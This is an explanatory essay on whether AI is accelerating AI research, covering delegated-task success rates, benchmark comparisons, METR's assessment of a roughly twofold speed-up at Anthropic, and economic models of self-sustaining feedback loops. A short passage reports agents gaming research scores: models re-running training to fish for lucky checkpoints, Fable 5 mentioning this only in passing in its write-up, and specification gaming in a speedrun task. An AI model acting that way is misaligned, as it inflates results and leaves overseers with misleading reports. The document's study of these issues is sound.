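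OpenAI has measured something closer to everyday work at an AI company, the share of tasks that its agents complete after researchers hand them over. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimates:

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided in March 2026 | Completed unaided in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
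| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months. In October the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The lower figure is hard to explain by ease of checking alone, because Greenblatt considers infrastructure and efficiency work easier to check than most AI research.

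The overall rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The rates will understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to delegate only what agents do well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that agents now write code and run experiments at AI companies, and sometimes test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

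### How well other tests predict these scores

The Vals index is also a rough check on whether a jump on a general test carries over to AI research. It averages scores on four research tasks, on a scale where 0 is the starting point and 0.5 matches a reference result. The table compares models' scores on the index with their scores on ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Vals RSI Index |
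| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | about 0.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 0.38 |

The same models rank lowest and highest on both measures, but the middle three are in the opposite order. Even this partial agreement may have little to do with puzzle-solving, because newer models tend to be better at most things, so old and new models will rank similarly on almost any two tests.

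The most informative case is Astra, which scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 but only 0.03 higher on the Vals index. Its score for training a small language model rose from 0.36 to 0.48. But it did worse than Sol at improving the harness of a model that grades web applications. Sol's harness agreed with human graders 78% of the time, and Astra's only 68%. Vals AI found that Astra had chosen a design that looked better during development but worked poorly on new applications.

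OpenAI's figures for delegated tasks rose more steadily than the puzzle scores. Between March and October, the success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, which nearly tripled the odds of success. By September, the odds corresponding to the best ARC-AGI-3 score had grown more than 300-fold. Part of this difference is expected, because scores rise more gradually on a mixture of easy and hard tasks than on a set of similar ones. But anyone who had used the puzzle games to predict how much more useful agents would become in research would have greatly overestimated the gain.

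We have less evidence on whether skill at mathematics carries over to AI research. Neither Epoch's trial nor the one by Kirgis and colleagues included the model behind OpenAI's October results, so it might be better at AI research than the models they tested. Still, Sol belonged to a generation that was already strong at mathematics, and it got only 15% of the way to a single human discovery in AI.

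People who follow the field closely also found it hard to predict where agents would fail. Before their trial, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators, whose median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Most correctly expected it to fail for lack of creativity and judgement. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen.

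A jump in general reasoning or mathematics is a reason to expect some improvement at AI research, especially in work with clear instructions and results that are easy to check. The improvement need not be similar in size to the jump. A large gain on tests of AI research itself would be more relevant, but it would raise the same doubts about measurement.

Agents can raise a research score without improving the research. In Epoch's trial, Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. In another experiment, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to speed up the training of an image-recognition network. As the title indicates, Fable 5 was the best at the task and also at following the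 wording of the rules while defeating their purpose. METR (2026) also warned that its time-horizon measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it chose to analyse the results.

Noise is a problem even when agents follow the rules. In the Vals task on improving a grader, identical harnesses could get noticeably different scores, so the model Qwen 3.8 Max began submitting unchanged copies alongside its new versions to check how much of any gain was due to chance. Its final harness scored between 70.7% and 74.6% in three tests, a spread larger than the gap between many neighbouring models in the ranking.

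RSI Bench takes precautions, such as hiding the final test and having agents try to cheat on a task before accepting it. But it launched only in December 2026, so it has no long record of scores to compare a jump with. GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 29.7%, and two models are too few to show whether that gain is unusual. Companies may also begin training on similar tasks. On most benchmarks, such training makes a higher score less informative about general ability. On RSI Bench, it might also make the models better at AI research, so a higher score could reflect a real gain in that skill even if the models had improved at little else.

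## Whether AI is causing faster progress, and whether that would sustain itself

RSI Bench and similar tests measure what an agent can do alone on a set task. They can't show whether AI is making a company's models improve faster, because that also depends on how people use the agents and on what else the research needs. The best evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. If METR is right, AI-driven acceleration has begun at one company. Whether it can sustain itself depends on how much each gain in ability adds to the next.

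### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training runs, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

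METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published measurement behind this is Anthropic's own capabilities index, the AECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

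The result depends on how METR does the analysis. Other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look more exceptional than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with other companies misleading instead.

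METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. If the pace has risen to 1.9 times its old level, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times (80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72). Lifland and colleagues also use 1.7. METR's guess applies only to the present, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a part when progress began to speed up in late 2025.

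METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't cause the speed-up. The arrival of reasoning models, which Epoch AI linked to an earlier acceleration, isn't an obvious explanation either. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, so METR's baseline already includes a year of progress with them. People may still have found better ways to train such models since then, and Anthropic has hired more researchers.

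The speed-up is also well short of full recursive self-improvement. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

Outsiders can debate how steep the trend is, but they can check little of the evidence about its cause and have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

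According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, which is a reason to trust that judgement. METR also disclosed several reasons for caution. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

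### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, meeting it requires that the company observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

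In April 2026 Anthropic said it was "well short of" such a doubling. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

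METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning.

Shortly before METR published its findings, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met the threshold.

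Both 1.97 and 1.9 are within measurement uncertainty of 2, so the change from "not yet" to "met" is little evidence of how the pace changed between August and November. The policy needed a threshold somewhere, and Anthropic's estimates had been close to it for months.

### A jump with a smaller change of slope

METR's figure of 1.9 comes from fitting one steeper line to all the scores since October 2025. On the same graph, dprkay instead fitted a one-off jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one.

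The two readings are hard to tell apart after only a year. If the old slope was 15.5 points a year, a slope 1.9 times as steep adds a little over 29 points in the first year. So does a jump of 4 points followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one (about 25 points a year). They differ in the second year, when the steeper line would add another 29 points and the other only 25.

Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out the explanation that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. One could still argue for that explanation using only the public models. Including the unreleased ones also raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay points out that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and thinks they are versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less independent evidence than separate models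 would.

A better model also takes time to affect its successors, because researchers must learn to use it and then train something new. When dprkay allowed ten weeks for this after an early version of Mythos Preview, the later slope was 1.69 times the old one. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times its old level for much of 2026 and has recently reached about twice the old level.

METR's report quotes eleven Anthropic researchers, three of whom pointed to causes of faster progress other than AI. Two mentioned hiring, which one ranked as the top cause and the other ranked in the top two. The third favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted.

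### How researchers' speed converts into progress

To double the overall speed of progress, AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as productive, because they still need computing power for experiments to test their ideas, and working faster doesn't give them more of it. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so the speed of research rises with the square root of labour. If AI let every researcher do four times as much work, research would be only twice as fast.

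Research of this kind improves software (algorithms and training methods). Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. Suppose each source accounts for half of ordinary progress. If software improves twice as fast and computing power grows as before, the overall pace rises from 0.5 + 0.5 to 1 + 0.5, or 1.5 times the old pace. Doubling the overall pace would require software to improve three times as fast (1.5 + 0.5), which would take nine times the labour.

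Allowing for uncertainty about these assumptions, Cotra puts the necessary uplift at about four to nine times. Her best guess is higher, at around ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Each further improvement then takes more work, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. She compares a tenfold uplift to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. A team of ten would achieve less than one such researcher, because its members would have to coordinate.

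Estimates of how much AI raises staff output vary widely. When Anthropic surveyed its staff in March 2026, the median answer was about four times. Cotra mentions informal reports of about twelve times from staff using the newest internal models.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly chose the tasks for which software developers could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the model in question posed very little risk of this kind, but for other reasons.

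Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from Anthropic's code output. Contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. If they used to spend half their time on coding, and AI didn't help with the other half, their total uplift under a standard economic model would be the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

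Kwa's estimate of total uplift stays between about 2.75 and 3.1 whether coding is a good or poor substitute for the rest of the job. If code is of little use without more thinking and planning, researchers will shift their time away from coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on it, and a fourfold gain per hour is enough for the same eightfold increase.

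The weakness is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. AI may write more lines for the same purpose, or people may have it build things they would never have bothered to write themselves. METR's experiment gives a rough figure of 1.83 for how many times as long AI's code is for the same function. Using that figure, a version of the model that separates routine from important code gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is around 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it.

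According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had been more sceptical, expecting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026 as a whole. Greenblatt has suggested that research speed rises with labour to the power of 0.55, close to Cotra's square root. If his forecast referred to research speed, it corresponds to a labour uplift of roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times.

The table applies the same conversion to several of these figures, on the assumption that software progress rises as the square root of labour and makes up half of ordinary progress. The conversion doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find.

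| Estimate of labour uplift | Uplift | Software progress | Overall progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt's expectation for 2026 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Kwa, from code output | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Informal staff reports, autumn 2026 | 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

For AI alone to raise the pace to 1.7 times its old level, software would have to improve 2.4 times as fast, which would take nearly six times the labour. That is above the spring estimates and below the autumn ones. Uplift may have grown very quickly between spring and autumn, as the staff reports suggest. Otherwise, either the conversion is too pessimistic or METR attributes too much of the speed-up to AI.

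### When a feedback loop sustains itself

AI can speed up research without causing a self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines such an acceleration as one in which progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

Their analysis uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. In a simple loop, better algorithms make AI more able, more able AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Suppose that:

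- 1% better algorithms make AI 2% more able
- 1% more able AI adds 0.4% to research effort
- 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% better

The loop sustains itself if the product of the three is greater than 1. Here the product is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, so an initial 10% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 8%, then 6.4%, then about 5%, and the gains shrink toward zero. If more able AI added 0.6% to research effort instead of 0.4%, the product would be 1.2, and the same 10% would lead to 12%, then 14.4%, then more than 17%.

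The product can be below 1 even if AI does all the research, because algorithms may become harder to improve or another input may limit the research. In this model, an intelligence explosion follows only if the whole loop is strong enough, whereas I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated each part from published data. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year, and research effort has grown at about the same rate, which gives a return to research of 1. Comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them suggests that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With these figures, the product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index adds at least 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7,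 so to meet that threshold, its arrival alone would have had to make Anthropic's research effort at least 15% more productive.

They then made a generous estimate of the actual gain. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more. If researchers have since become four times as productive, as the staff survey suggests, each point added about 9% to their productivity. That puts the product at about 0.6. The researchers conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger.

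The real product may be lower, because quadrupling people's productivity doesn't quadruple total research effort. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, effort would have roughly doubled, each point would have added about 5%, and the product would be about 0.3.

The return to research may also be higher. The threefold figure for algorithms comes from a 2024 study of pre-training alone. A 2026 estimate for all stages of training, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, is tenfold a year. Using that estimate in their formula doubles the return to research and lowers the necessary gain from 15% to about 7% per point. A gain of 9% would then be enough, but 5% would not. So whether the loop already sustains itself depends on how fast algorithms improve and how much AI adds to total effort, neither of which outsiders can measure well.

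Even if a loop's product starts above 1, it might not stay there, because of Amdahl's law. If AI can improve only a process that makes up half the cost of training, each doubling of that process's efficiency brings a smaller overall gain (33%, then 20%, then 11%), even though AI is improving its part as quickly as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They consider spurts likely because they expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making finished models run faster.

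AI might also get much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Scores on coding and research tests could then rise faster and faster with little effect on the wider economy. Revenue from more able models could strengthen the acceleration by paying for chips and data that make the next models better. This commercial loop works more slowly than the loop in which AI improves algorithms, because companies have to raise money and build data centres.

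### Why the pace alone can't reveal the loop

A loop with a product below 1 can still make progress much faster. Suppose the product is 0.5. New chips and staff bring one unit of progress, which leads to another half unit through better AI, then a quarter, then an eighth. The total approaches two units. In general, the loop multiplies the pace that outside inputs would produce by

1 / (1 − product)

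once the pace has had time to settle. A product of 0.3 gives 1.4 times the old pace, 0.5 gives 2 times and 0.9 gives 10 times. In all these cases, progress would slow down if computing power and staff stopped growing.

The same arithmetic applies to nuclear reactions. If each splitting atom causes, on average, less than one other to split, a piece of uranium still multiplies the neutrons it receives from an outside source, but the reaction fades once the source is removed. Criticality is the point at which the reaction can continue without the source.

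A product of 0.5, close to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.6, would therefore eventually produce METR's doubling. The doubling would also be consistent with a product that has recently risen above 1, because the pace would double on its way to higher values.

A self-sustaining loop can also exist before it is detectable in the scores. Suppose AI initially adds 1% to the pace of progress, and this contribution becomes 10% larger with each new generation of models. After about 24 generations, AI would add only about 10% to the pace, too little to distinguish from the errors in an index such as the AECI. If new generations arrived every two months, that would take four years. After another 24 generations of growth at the same rate, AI would contribute about as much as all other sources of progress combined.

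Both facts make a benchmark jump weaker evidence about the loop. For example, a jump might have a 40% chance of occurring in a given year if the loop sustains itself and a 30% chance if it doesn't, because chips, staff and a loop below 1 can also produce rapid progress. Someone who gives a self-sustaining loop a 10% chance should then raise that to only about 13% after a jump. A year without a jump should lower it to just under 9%, since the loop might still be too small to notice.

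Measuring how much research effort each new model adds would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ideally, a company would also give randomly chosen teams extra labour or computing power and compare what they achieved. Because that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

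### What METR's findings should change

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that someone might draw from METR's findings, that AI will soon be able to do all AI research and that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. He finds the evidence for early automation strong, because AI is already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. The evidence for an intelligence explosion seems to him only moderate, a view he reaches by examining each step of the feedback loop in turn.

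He has changed his mind most about how much research labour a more capable model provides. A moderate rise in index scores seems to have brought a very large rise in that labour.

Davidson is less sure how much that labour adds to total research effort. On a strict view of bottlenecks, extra labour achieves little unless the computing power for experiments grows faster too. METR found that progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, and Davidson thinks this rules out the strictest versions of that view. But computing power for experiments could still limit progress later, which he had always considered more plausible. Some algorithms may also help only in very large training runs, so software progress could slow if the runs stopped growing. METR reported no foreseeable bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

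He has raised his estimate of how much research effort improves models only slightly, because some recent progress came from new training methods that simply worked well. He thinks someone who accepts that progress sped up but doubts that AI caused it should raise this estimate more, since they have to explain the speed-up by ordinary effort achieving more. Hiring and one-off gains could explain part of the speed-up instead, and the index may exaggerate its size.

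A rough calculation supports Davidson's caution. Suppose AI made Anthropic's researchers no more productive a year ago and makes them ten times as productive today, as Cotra guesses. The company's scores rose by about 29 points in that year. If points on Anthropic's index are worth about the same as points on Epoch's, each point added about 8% to researchers' output on average, less than the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate requires. But most of the gain may have come from the latest few points, in which case each point now adds more than 8%. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's findings that recent points must have added more than earlier ones, and they are more confident than Davidson that progress will keep accelerating.

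Cotra's extrapolation assumes that the speed-up will compound, with better AI helping researchers work faster and so build still better AI sooner. She writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Simple arithmetic shows how that could happen. Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in twelve months. If the next two years' worth takes six months, the next three, and so on, the total never exceeds twelve months, however many steps there are.

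The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that each step takes half as long as the one before. If each took 80% as long, the following steps would take 9.6 months, then 7.7, then 6.1, and so on, for a total of four years. If the pace settled at twice its old level, as it would with a product of 0.5, every step would take twelve months and the total would grow without limit. One year of faster progress, with most of the evidence about its causes redacted, isn't enough to choose between these cases. Cotra herself calls the extrapolation naive. But Davidson's reply is less reassuring than it may sound, because he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if no explosion follows, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

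In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, posted on the economist Noah Smith's blog in September, before METR published its assessment, Ramez Naam (2026) challenged people who expect a rapid take-off. He had earlier converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's scale and found it close to the public trend. METR's assessment answers part of his challenge, because it includes internal models he couldn't have seen, and their scores are hard to explain without a faster trend at Anthropic. But a doubled pace isn't an explosion, and the figure for all developers is only 1.4.

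A self-sustaining loop might exist without being visible yet, but that possibility is no reason to think that one does. Anthropic's next year of scores would be better evidence, provided outsiders could also see how fast its computing power and staff had grown. If those inputs grow as they did before and the scores again rise by about 29 points, the pace will have steadied, as it would with a loop that multiplies progress without sustaining it. A rise of 50 or 60 points would be much harder for Naam to explain.
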